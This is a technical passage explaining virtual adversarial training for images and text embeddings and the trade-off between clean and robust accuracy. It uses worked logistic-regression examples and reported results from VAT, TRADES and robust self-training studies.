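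1. Compute the prediction at x and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random unit vector v.
3. Repeat K times: compute the gradient of D at δ = ξv and rescale it to length one to get the new v.
4. Set δ = εv.
5. Compute the gradient of the smoothness term with respect to θ, treating δ and the prediction at x as constants. Multiply it by α, add the gradient of the labelled loss, and update θ.

With K = 1, this resembles the L2 version of FGSM, except that the gradient comes from a point slightly away from x and the loss is a divergence from the model's own prediction.

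Step 5 treats δ and the prediction at x as constants partly because this worked better in experiments. Miyato and colleagues first tried to account for the dependence of δ on θ, but that derivative was so volatile that the regularisation did not work. Ignoring it gave better accuracy on new data, and fixing the prediction at x improved accuracy further. The fixed prediction acts as a target, so the update directly moves only the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, also found the fixed target important when he repeated one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, although a related penalty for image generators worked better without it.

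### Why one iteration is usually enough, and what it costs

Using more than one iteration did not reduce test error. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Miyato and colleagues measured errors of 14.18, 14.19 and 14.25 percent for K = 1, 2 and 4. The divergence found by the search rose sharply between K = 0 (random noise) and K = 1, then levelled off. They inferred that λ₁ was much larger than λ₂ in their models, and warned that other models and data might need more iterations.

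The low rank of H gives a further reason. A single multiplication by H removes the components of v along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. For CIFAR-10, one iteration reduces a random vector in 3,072 dimensions to a combination of at most nine sensitive directions, and later iterations only change their proportions.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, compute the leading eigenvector exactly, using a small matrix with one row and one column per class. Building that matrix requires the gradient of every class's log-probability, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes, whereas a power iteration needs only one gradient regardless of that number.

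A VAT step takes K + 2 pairs of forward and backward passes: one for the labelled loss, K for the search and one for the smoothness term. With K = 1, that is about three times the computation of ordinary training, compared with eight times for seven-step PGD. The threefold figure applies when both terms use the same examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with few labels, the labelled loss used 32 images per update and the smoothness term used 128, so each update took at least nine times as much computation as an update on the labelled images alone.

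The procedure has changed little since. *TRADES*, a later method for making image classifiers robust, also penalises the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions. VAT is still used as a regulariser, for example on time series in *CPDA* (2026).

### The logistic example, continued

The classifier from the earlier example has weights w = (3, 4), and at the input (0.2, 0.1) its score is 1.0 and its probability of "positive" is p = 0.731. For a logistic classifier the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Here p(1 − p) is 0.1966, which gives

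H = [ 1.770  2.359 ; 2.359  3.146 ]

The leading eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the weights, with eigenvalue 0.1966 × 25 = 4.915. The other eigenvalue is zero. Starting power iteration from v = (1, 0) gives Hv = (1.770, 2.359), and rescaling to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), so one iteration finds the leading eigenvector exactly.

With an L2 budget of 0.1, the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.1² × 4.915 = 0.0246. The exact divergence is 0.0263 if the input moves 0.1 towards the decision boundary, which lowers the score to 0.5, and 0.0226 if it moves 0.1 away, which raises the score to 1.5. The second-order formula gives the same value for both because reversing δ leaves δᵀHδ unchanged. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out that an eigenvector determines a line but not which way to move along it. In VAT, the random start determines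 the direction. In this example, half of all searches would return the perturbation that makes the classifier more confident, which an attack on the true label would never choose.

For logistic regression, Miyato and colleagues derived VAT's smoothness term as approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂². This is L2 weight decay (a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector) multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided classifier and about 0.01 for one that is 99 percent sure. The penalty is therefore strongest near the decision boundary. Deep networks have no such simple formula in terms of their weights, which the group saw as a reason to penalise changes in the output directly. The effect of shrinking a first-layer weight depends on all the layers above it, whereas the smoothness term is the same for any two sets of parameters that produce the same predictions.

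### Random directions in many dimensions

A perturbation of length ε in a random direction makes some angle φ with the weight vector. Only the component along the weight vector changes the score, so the predicted divergence is ½ε²λ₁cos²φ. The average of cos²φ over all directions in two dimensions is one half, so in the two-dimensional example random perturbations of length 0.1 produce an average divergence of 0.0123, half the worst case.

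In d dimensions the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. A random perturbation therefore has an average effect of

½ε²(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d

If the model is sensitive to only one direction, random noise has on average 1/d of the effect of a VAT perturbation of the same size, where d is the number of input dimensions. For an MNIST image, with 784 pixels, that is about 0.13 percent. Even if a ten-class model were equally sensitive in all nine possible directions, random noise would have just over 1 percent of the worst-case effect.

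Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the corresponding result for distances. A random perturbation typically has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change a linear classifier's answer. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly, and their estimates closely matched measurements on image networks.

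A larger ε or α could make up for the weak average effect of random noise, but noise and VAT would still penalise different things. Abbas and colleagues showed that, for small perturbations, VAT reduces the largest eigenvalue of H, while random noise reduces the sum of all the eigenvalues. Miyato and colleagues argued that if a model is too sensitive in one particular direction, smoothing it equally in every direction is a poor remedy. This argument is weakest when one eigenvalue dominates, which is also when VAT works most easily. The sum and the maximum are then nearly equal, so after rescaling the two methods penalise almost the same thing on average.

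The remaining difference between random perturbations and VAT is variance. Most random directions are almost perpendicular to the sensitive one and a few come relatively close to it, so the random penalty varies widely between draws. With a single sensitive direction and many dimensions, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times its mean. VAT's penalty varies much less because its search finds nearly the same direction, up to sign, every time.

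Miyato and colleagues tested whether this variance explains the whole advantage. On MNIST, the relative spread of the smoothness term's gradient was up to three times as large with random noise as with VAT. They therefore averaged nine random perturbations per update, which cuts the spread due to the random draws to a third, and tuned α for the noise method to 7. VAT with α = 1 still had the lower error, so they concluded that taking the maximum has a benefit of its own. However, the noise method may still have been applying a much weaker penalty. Both methods used ε = 2, where the second-order estimate implies that noise would need an α of at least 87 to match VAT's average penalty, though the estimate may not hold for so large a perturbation.

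### How the budget and the smoothness weight trade off

Substituting the approximate maximum into the objective gives a smoothness term of

½ αε² × (the average of λ₁ over the data)

When ε is small, only the product αε² matters. Doubling ε has the same effect as multiplying α by four, so there is no need to search over both. Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 in all their main experiments and tuned only ε.

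The equivalence lasts only as long as the second-order approximation does. For the logistic classifier, the divergences are:

| L2 budget ε | Predicted, ½ε²λ₁ | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0246 | 0.0263 | 0.0226 |
| 0.4 | 0.393 | 0.462 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 9.83 | 6.00 | 2.38 |

Between the first and last rows, ε² grows by a factor of 400, but the exact worst-case divergence grows by a factor of only about 230. Once the perturbed prediction is confidently wrong, the divergence rises roughly in proportion to ε. The direction of the perturbation also starts to matter. At ε = 2, a search that moves away from the boundary finds less than half of the worst-case divergence.

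In a deep network, the smoothness weight α changes only how strongly training penalises a change in the prediction, whereas the budget ε also determines how far from each example the prediction should stay the same. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Suzuki and Sato, 2020) describes the problems with setting ε too small or too large. If two examples of the same class are more than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods do not meet, and a decision boundary can pass between them without penalty. If ε is too large, the neighbourhood of one example reaches into another class, and the smoothness term penalises different predictions on inputs that should have different labels. Increasing α cannot fix the first problem, and decreasing it only lessens the second.

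The budgets that worked best were not small. On CIFAR-10, the best ε produced images that Miyato and colleagues described as close to complete corruption. Fixing α at 1 was convenient and worked in their experiments, but the second-order argument does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere. For larger budgets, they recommended tuning ε and α together.

### Results against random perturbation

For the comparison, Miyato and colleagues ran the same training procedure with K = 0, which leaves the random direction as it is. On MNIST with all its labels they tuned ε separately for each method and allowed noise budgets of up to 50, ten times the maximum for VAT, which goes a long way towards offsetting noise's weaker effect. These are the test errors in percent (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers):

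| Data | Labelled examples | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |

VAT beat random noise in every comparison, but noise also reduced error. The MNIST network trained with all labels and neither method had an error of 1.11 percent, so random perturbation alone gave more than half of VAT's improvement. On CIFAR-10 with all labels, the error with neither method was 6.67 percent, and noise gave a little over two fifths of the improvement. By contrast, the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with noise had almost no resistance to FGSM. The exact direction of the perturbation seems to matter much less for accuracy on ordinary inputs than for resistance to attack.

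On MNIST, with every example labeled, adversarial training on the true labels with an L2 budget had an error of 0.71 percent, slightly worse than VAT's 0.64. The gap is hardly larger than the variation between training runs, but giving up the label evidently did not increase the error here.

VAT also made networks more robust to its own perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with VAT misclassified far fewer perturbed images than an ordinary network, including images perturbed to fool the ordinary one. The experiment used only perturbations found by VAT's search, so it provides little evidence about resistance to a stronger attack such as PGD.

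Researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully, which flatters its results. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods using the same network and 1,000 tuning trials each. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, training on the labels alone gave an error of 20.26 percent. The Π-Model, which penalises differences between predictions under random noise, dropout and image shifts, reached 16.37 percent, and VAT reached 13.86. On SVHN, VAT had an error of 5.63 percent, Mean Teacher 5.65 and the Π-Model 7.19. Mean Teacher also uses random perturbations, but it takes its target predictions from a running average of the model's past parameters. On that dataset, a steadier target therefore helped about as much as choosing perturbations adversarially.

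Oliver and colleagues also found that these methods can lose much of their benefit when the unlabelled images belong to different classes from the labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a simpler use of extra data outperformed all of them. A network trained first on ImageNet and then on the 4,000 labelled images had an error of 12.09 percent, compared with 13.13 percent for the best version of VAT, which added a term rewarding confident predictions.

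## Moving the perturbation from words to embeddings, 2016 to 2018

Virtual adversarial training suits problems with few labels and plenty of raw data, which text problems usually have, but one-hot word vectors are hard to perturb usefully. Any two different one-hot vectors are exactly √2 apart in the L2 norm, whatever the words mean, so "fine" is as far from "good" as "bridge" is. A perturbation budget below √2 therefore permits no swaps, while a budget of √2 permits swapping any one word for any other. In their 2016 paper, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow perturbed the word embeddings instead.

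### The two updates

Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They first trained it to predict the next word, then to classify. Its input x is the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined end to end. On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the average review has 239 words and each embedding has 256 coordinates, so x has about 61,000 coordinates for an average review.

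The adversarial update is the L2 version of the fast gradient sign method:

g = ∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y),  δ = ε g/‖g‖₂

The perturbation budget ε applies to the whole text. Word t receives the perturbation ε gₜ/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the word embeddings and gₜ is the part for word t, so the words that affect the loss most receive the largest perturbations. Training then minimises ℓ(θ, x, y) + ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), with δ treated as a constant.

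The virtual adversarial update replaces the loss with the divergence from the model's own prediction. It takes the gradient at a small random vector d, because the gradient at zero vanishes:

g = ∇_d KL[ p(·|x, θ) ‖ p(·|x + d, θ) ],  δ = ε g/‖g‖₂

This is a single power iteration, as in the image experiments. The training loss is the ordinary loss on labelled texts plus the divergence at x + δ, averaged over labelled and unlabelled texts. The smoothness weight α stays at 1, so ε is the only new setting to tune.

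### The scale loophole

Pixels have a fixed scale, but embeddings are parameters, so training can change their scale. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the weights applied to them by 100. In the earlier toy example, "good" at (0.8, 0.1) and "fine" at (0.7, 0.3) would move from 0.22 apart to 22 apart. A perturbation of length 0.1, which used to cover nearly half that distance, would now cover less than half a percent of it. The adversarial loss would fall even though the model's predictions on real text stayed the same. Goodfellow and colleagues had run into the same problem when they perturbed hidden layers of image classifiers.

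Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by normalising the embeddings before perturbing them. If vₖ is the embedding of word k and fₖ is its frequency in the training texts, the model uses

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E[v]) / √Var[v]

E[v] = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ,  Var[v] = Σⱼ fⱼ(vⱼ − E[v])²

with each coordinate treated separately. Multiplying every embedding by 100 now multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100 and changes nothing. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 over the training text, so a 256-dimensional embedding has a typical length of √256 = 16. The frequency weights do leave a small gap, because a very rare word hardly affects the variance and its embedding could still grow. Normalisation did not itself improve accuracy. Without any perturbation, the IMDB error was 7.39 percent with it and 7.33 percent without.

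Some later groups dropped the step, including Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019) in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, because it lowered accuracy in their first experiments. Another remedy is to tie the budget to the size of the embeddings, so that inflating the embeddings also inflates the budget. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which continues the training of the language model GPT-2, limits each token's perturbation to 5 to 10 percent of the average length of the embedding vectors in the batch.

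### Results on text classification

Miyato and colleagues reported these test errors, in percent. Elec contains Amazon reviews of electronics, RCV1 contains Reuters news articles sorted by topic, and Rotten Tomatoes contains snippets from film reviews. The baseline already included language-model pre-training and dropout on the embeddings.

| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
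| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 17.9 |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20 | – | – | – |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled texts | 6.78 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 16.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 19.1 |
| Both | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | 16.6 |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training matched the best previous error rate, 5.94 percent, which came from a more complicated model. Training with random noise on labelled reviews alone lowered the error by only 0.19 points, or about 48 of the 25,000 test reviews, which could easily be chance. Adversarial training on the same reviews corrected nearly 300. Random noise has little effect for the same reason as in images. With 61,000 coordinates, only about 0.4 percent of a typical random perturbation's length points in the damaging direction.

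Noise did better with the 50,000 unlabelled reviews, where its improvement was about two fifths as large as that from virtual adversarial training. That ratio is close to the one on CIFAR-10 with all labels. The comparison may also somewhat overstate the advantage of the adversarial methods, since Miyato and colleagues describe tuning ε for those methods but do not mention tuning the size of the noise.

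Virtual adversarial training may have beaten adversarial training on IMDB because of its different loss or because it used more text. Sachan and colleagues tested the two explanations separately on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each review in both directions. With labelled reviews only, adversarial training lowered the error from 6.43 to 5.96 percent and virtual adversarial training lowered it to 5.98 percent. The choice of loss therefore made almost no difference. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the virtual adversarial error to 5.52 percent, so its advantage evidently came from the extra text.

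### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Perturbing the embeddings during training also rearranged them. A language model gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar places, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". Miyato and colleagues measured nearness by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

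| Training | Rank of "bad" among neighbours of "good" | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 0.361 |
| Random noise | 6 | 0.377 |
| Adversarial | 19 | 0.463 |
| Virtual adversarial | 21 | 0.464 |

"Good" also fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Words of similar sentiment moved closer together. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" were at distances of 0.244 to 0.399 under the baseline and noise, and 0.159 to 0.331 under the two adversarial methods. The paper suggests that adversarial training penalises a model if a small shift can reverse a sentence's meaning, which pushes apart words that play the same grammatical role but carry opposite sentiment.

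This is probably right for their model, because the baseline was trained on the same labels and still kept "bad" close to "good". But adversarial training is not always necessary to separate the two words. In the experiments by Sachan and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" before training on the labels, and ordinary training was enough to remove it from that group.

### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

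On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9 to 19.1 percent. The dataset has only 9,596 labelled training snippets, averaging 20 words, and no unlabelled text, so Miyato and colleagues added the shortest reviews from a set of 7.9 million Amazon reviews. They suggested that the smoothness term on the unlabelled text had outweighed the labelled loss, so that the model favoured stable predictions over correct ones. A few thousand short labelled snippets may not be enough to keep the model from giving every text the same answer, which would satisfy the smoothness term trivially.

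The table gives some support to this explanation. When the adversarial loss on the labelled snippets joined the smoothness term, the error fell to 16.6 percent, the lowest of all. Sachan and colleagues also found that accuracy on IMDB fell sharply when the unlabelled reviews outnumbered the 25,000 labelled ones. Quantity alone cannot explain the increase in error, though, because virtual adversarial training still helped on RCV1, which had 43 unlabelled articles for each labelled one. The Amazon reviews also covered other products and came from other writers, and mismatched unlabelled data had hurt these methods on images. A smaller α would have tested the explanation directly, but α stayed at 1. The increase is modest, about 13 of the 1,066 test snippets on average over five random splits.

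### Regulariser or defence

Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to relate perturbations back to actual words. They built each perturbation from the directions between the original word and its ten or so nearest neighbours, then interpreted the strongest direction as a suggested substitution. This makes a perturbation readable, but the perturbed vector can still lie far from the suggested word or mix several directions.

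Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, drew a different conclusion from the same mismatch. They called an attacker who perturbs the embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who changes the text, because the first can produce vectors that no text produces. The argument is incomplete, since a strictly stronger attacker must also be able to reach every point that the text attacker can.

Suppose a text attacker swaps some words, and the swap at position t moves that word's embedding by a distance dₜ. With one L2 budget for the whole text, the altered text lies within reach only if

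√(Σₜ dₜ²) ≤ ε

The claim is true if the budget covers every text the attacker may write, because the highest loss within the budget is then at least as high as the highest loss from any swap. A permitted text outside the budget may cause a higher loss than any perturbation inside it. In the toy example, a budget of 0.25 covers one swap of "good" for "fine", but four such swaps need 0.45. Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of embeddings, so a budget for shifting existing embeddings does not cover these edits. Even if the budget covers every permitted text, a one-step search may miss the highest loss within it.

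The budgets in use have often been too small to turn one word into another. On IMDB, Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked very well for both methods. After adversarial training, the closest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of at least 0.159. If both vectors have the typical length of 16, they are about 9 apart, so the budget for an entire review is too small to replace that one word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports exact L∞ distances for a very small version of BERT: 0.030 between the closest pair of tokens and a median of 0.106 from a token to its nearest neighbour, compared with budgets of 0.001 to 0.002. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that even after substantial perturbations, the nearest token to each embedding was still the original one.

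If the budget were large enough to include the useful synonyms of "good", it would probably also include "bad", which was closer to "good" than "excellent" was in the baseline classifier. Training would then push the model to give "good" and "bad" the same label. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the ball with the convex hull of a word's listed substitutes, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The hull covers every permitted swap and leaves out most of the unrelated space around the word.

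A budget that doesn't cover word swaps gives no guarantee against them, but smoothing could still help to some degree. Only attacks on real text can settle whether it does. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It proves, for a simplified transformer, an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. However, the attacked inputs in this model are continuous vectors, so the theorem does not cover swaps between discrete words.

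### Language modelling and translation

Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to predicting the next word. Their models summarise the preceding text as a vector h and score each candidate word i by wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is the word's output embedding. Perturbing the correct word's embedding to lower its score as much as possible has an exact solution:

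δ = −ε h/‖h‖₂

The score falls by ε‖h‖₂, and the search needs no extra pass through the network. Here ε is 0.5 percent of the length of each word's embedding.

This version makes clear why word embeddings move apart. If another word's embedding lay within ε of wᵢ, the adversary could move wᵢ onto it, and the correct word could no longer outscore its neighbour. A word that still scores highest under the worst perturbation must therefore be more than ε away from all others. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, the method lowered a strong model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among) from 57.30 to 55.01. Wang and colleagues also added a little random noise to the input embeddings, so the adversarial step may not account for all of the improvement.

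In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) found that replacing one word per sentence with a synonym changed 70 percent of the translations. They trained the translation model on sentences with random noise added to the embeddings or with some words replaced by similar ones. The "adversarial" part of their method was a second network trained to tell clean sentences from altered ones by their internal representations, while the translation model learned to make those representations indistinguishable.

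Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used the gradient to choose real words. For each position they attacked, they took ten words that a language model considered likely there and picked the one whose embedding lay most nearly in the direction of the gradient. They did this both in the source sentence and in the partial translation that the model reads as it writes. They also tested the embedding method of Miyato and colleagues on the same Chinese–English model. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100:

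| Training | Clean text | 15% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 35.71 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 45.11 | 36.44 |
| Gradient-chosen words | 46.95 | 39.89 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that a model can quickly absorb continuous perturbations. The scale loophole would produce that effect, but they did not investigate the cause. The table also does not isolate the benefit of using real words. When they altered only the source sentence, the clean score was 45.23, barely higher than with perturbed embeddings, and most of the gain came from altering the partial translation. Perturbed embeddings raised the score by 0.5 points on clean text and 0.7 on altered text, so most of the gain on altered text also appeared on clean text, as one would expect from a regulariser.

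## Clean accuracy against robustness, and the weight that sets the balance

On text, training with perturbed embeddings usually raised clean accuracy a little. On photographs, training against PGD lowers it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how the loss grows with the budget. They trained one network design against L∞ attacks of different sizes and tested each version against attacks of the size it had trained on (all figures in percent):

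| Budget (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20 | – | – |
| 2 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 0.00 |

Mixing unaltered images into training did not solve the problem. When they made up half of each batch, clean accuracy at a budget of 8 rose to 84.72 percent, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56 percent.

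With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the benefit on small sets to regularisation. This may partly explain why adversarial training has mostly improved accuracy on text, where labelled sets are small and budgets are modest. Liu and colleagues later reported that a smoothness term improved both clean accuracy and robustness in language models.

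### An example in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss of clean accuracy may be a property of the data, in which case no training method could remove it. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95 percent of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 3y/√d and variance 1.

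With d = 10,000, that mean is 0.03y, and a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging all the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The average therefore has the right sign 99.87 percent of the time, and this figure is the same for any d.

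An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06, twice the mean, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. The mean then becomes −0.03y, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier drops to 0.13 percent. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of less than 1 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95 percent accuracy under the attack.

Combining the features more cleverly does not help, because the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked positive example whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier has to give both the same answer. The strong feature is right in 95 percent of examples, attacked or clean, and wrong in the other 5 percent. Each point of clean error can therefore add at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 points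 of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this limit holds for every classifier, and more data would not change it. At 99 percent clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19 percent, and at 96 percent it cannot exceed 76 percent.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the strong feature must sometimes be wrong, since otherwise a classifier could rely on it alone and be perfect. Second, the budget must be large enough to move the weak features' average for one class to that of the other. With a budget of 0.015, a quarter of that size, the averaging classifier would still be right 93.3 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, no classifier for the task is both very accurate and robust, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge.

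People seem to be an example of classifiers that are both accurate and robust on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. A model that can no longer use those patterns would lose accuracy.

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, gives another reason to be careful with toy problems of this kind. In one experiment, a linear classifier trained with a budget 20 times the class mean had a test accuracy of 84.06 percent, compared with 84.12 percent without any attack. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 do not keep their accuracy under huge budgets. Hayes does not dispute the trade-off, but the result shows that findings about linear classifiers on normally distributed data may not carry over to real networks.

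### TRADES: splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, looked for a way to control the conflict. Their method, TRADES, starts from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

A model's robust error is the share of examples that it either gets wrong without any perturbation or gets right until some perturbation within the budget ε changes its answer. The boundary error is the share of the second kind, which lie on the correct side of the decision boundary but within ε of it. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7 percent and a robust error of 54.2 percent, so boundary error accounted for 41.5 points, most of the robust error.

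Training cannot minimise a count of errors directly, because the count gives no useful gradient. Suppose there are two classes and f(x) is a score whose sign gives the prediction. If a perturbation δ changes the prediction, f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, so their product is negative. Zhang and colleagues apply a smooth loss to this product, divided by a constant λ. The loss is at least 1 when the product is zero or negative, and falls towards zero as the product grows. The average loss under worst-case perturbations is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error, and training lowers this bound. They proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no tighter bound of this type exists.

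For more than two classes, the usual version replaces the product with a KL divergence:

min over θ of E[ ℓ(θ, x, y) + α max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL[ p(·|x, θ) ‖ p(·|x + δ, θ) ] ]

The smoothness weight α is 1/λ. Apart from the choice of norm, this objective is the VAT objective with a label for every example, and it can use unlabelled data as VAT does.

VAT usually takes one power iteration to find the perturbation, while TRADES adds slight random noise and then takes ten or more PGD steps, usually within an L∞ budget. When updating the parameters, VAT holds the clean prediction fixed. TRADES passes the gradient through both the clean and perturbed predictions, so training can also lower the penalty by moving the clean prediction towards the perturbed one.

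### The measured balance

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights. They kept the L∞ budget at 0.031, about 8/255, since α and ε are interchangeable only for very small perturbations. The attack in the test used 20 PGD steps, and accuracies are in percent:

| α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
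| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As α rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about four points between α = 0.1 and α = 1, about one point between 1 and 5, and less than half a point between 3 and 5. On MNIST, raising α from 0.1 to 5 with the same method increased robust accuracy from 91.09 to 95.65 percent and reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.41 to 99.16 percent.

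A better method can also improve clean and robust accuracy at once. On a larger network, TRADES with α = 1 had 88.64 percent clean and 49.14 percent robust accuracy, compared with 87.30 and 47.04 percent for PGD training. Raising α to 6 lowered TRADES's clean accuracy to 84.92 percent and raised its robust accuracy to 56.61 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an older regulariser that penalises changes in the prediction under random Gaussian noise, without searching for a damaging direction. The network's clean accuracy was 94.64 percent, close to the 95.29 percent of an ordinary network, but its robust accuracy was only 0.15 percent. This result matches the noise experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues and suggests that most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from training on the adversarial direction.

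The best weight depends on the network and the data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million synthetic images. Raising the weight α from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21 to 93.07 percent, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.31 percent with α = 3 and was 70.69 percent with α = 6.

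### Limited data as the cause

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, rejected the premise of Tsipras and colleagues, arguing that a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist because small perturbations are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. They proposed that training fails to find this classifier because data are limited, and showed that extra examples can do harm even when correctly labelled.

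In a simple example, a linear predictor has two features whose true weights are 1 and 0. The predictor uses the smallest weights that fit the training data, which are 0 and 0 when the data contain no information about either weight. If we add one correct example in which both features equal 1, so the target is 1, the smallest weights that fit become 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and have variances 1 and 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5.

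With enough varied data, the training examples fully determine the weights, and adversarial training no longer harms clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. But Tsipras and colleagues saw adversarial training go from helpful to harmful as the training set grew. Both findings may fit a single pattern in which the gap first widens with more data and then closes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that finds this pattern for weak attacks.

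If data are the problem, unlabelled images should help. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first guesses labels for the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on everything. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used 500,000 extra images to beat the best previous robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5 points. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images and looked at clean accuracy as well (in percent, with a budget of 8/255):

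| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD with self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |
| Smoothness term only on the unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |

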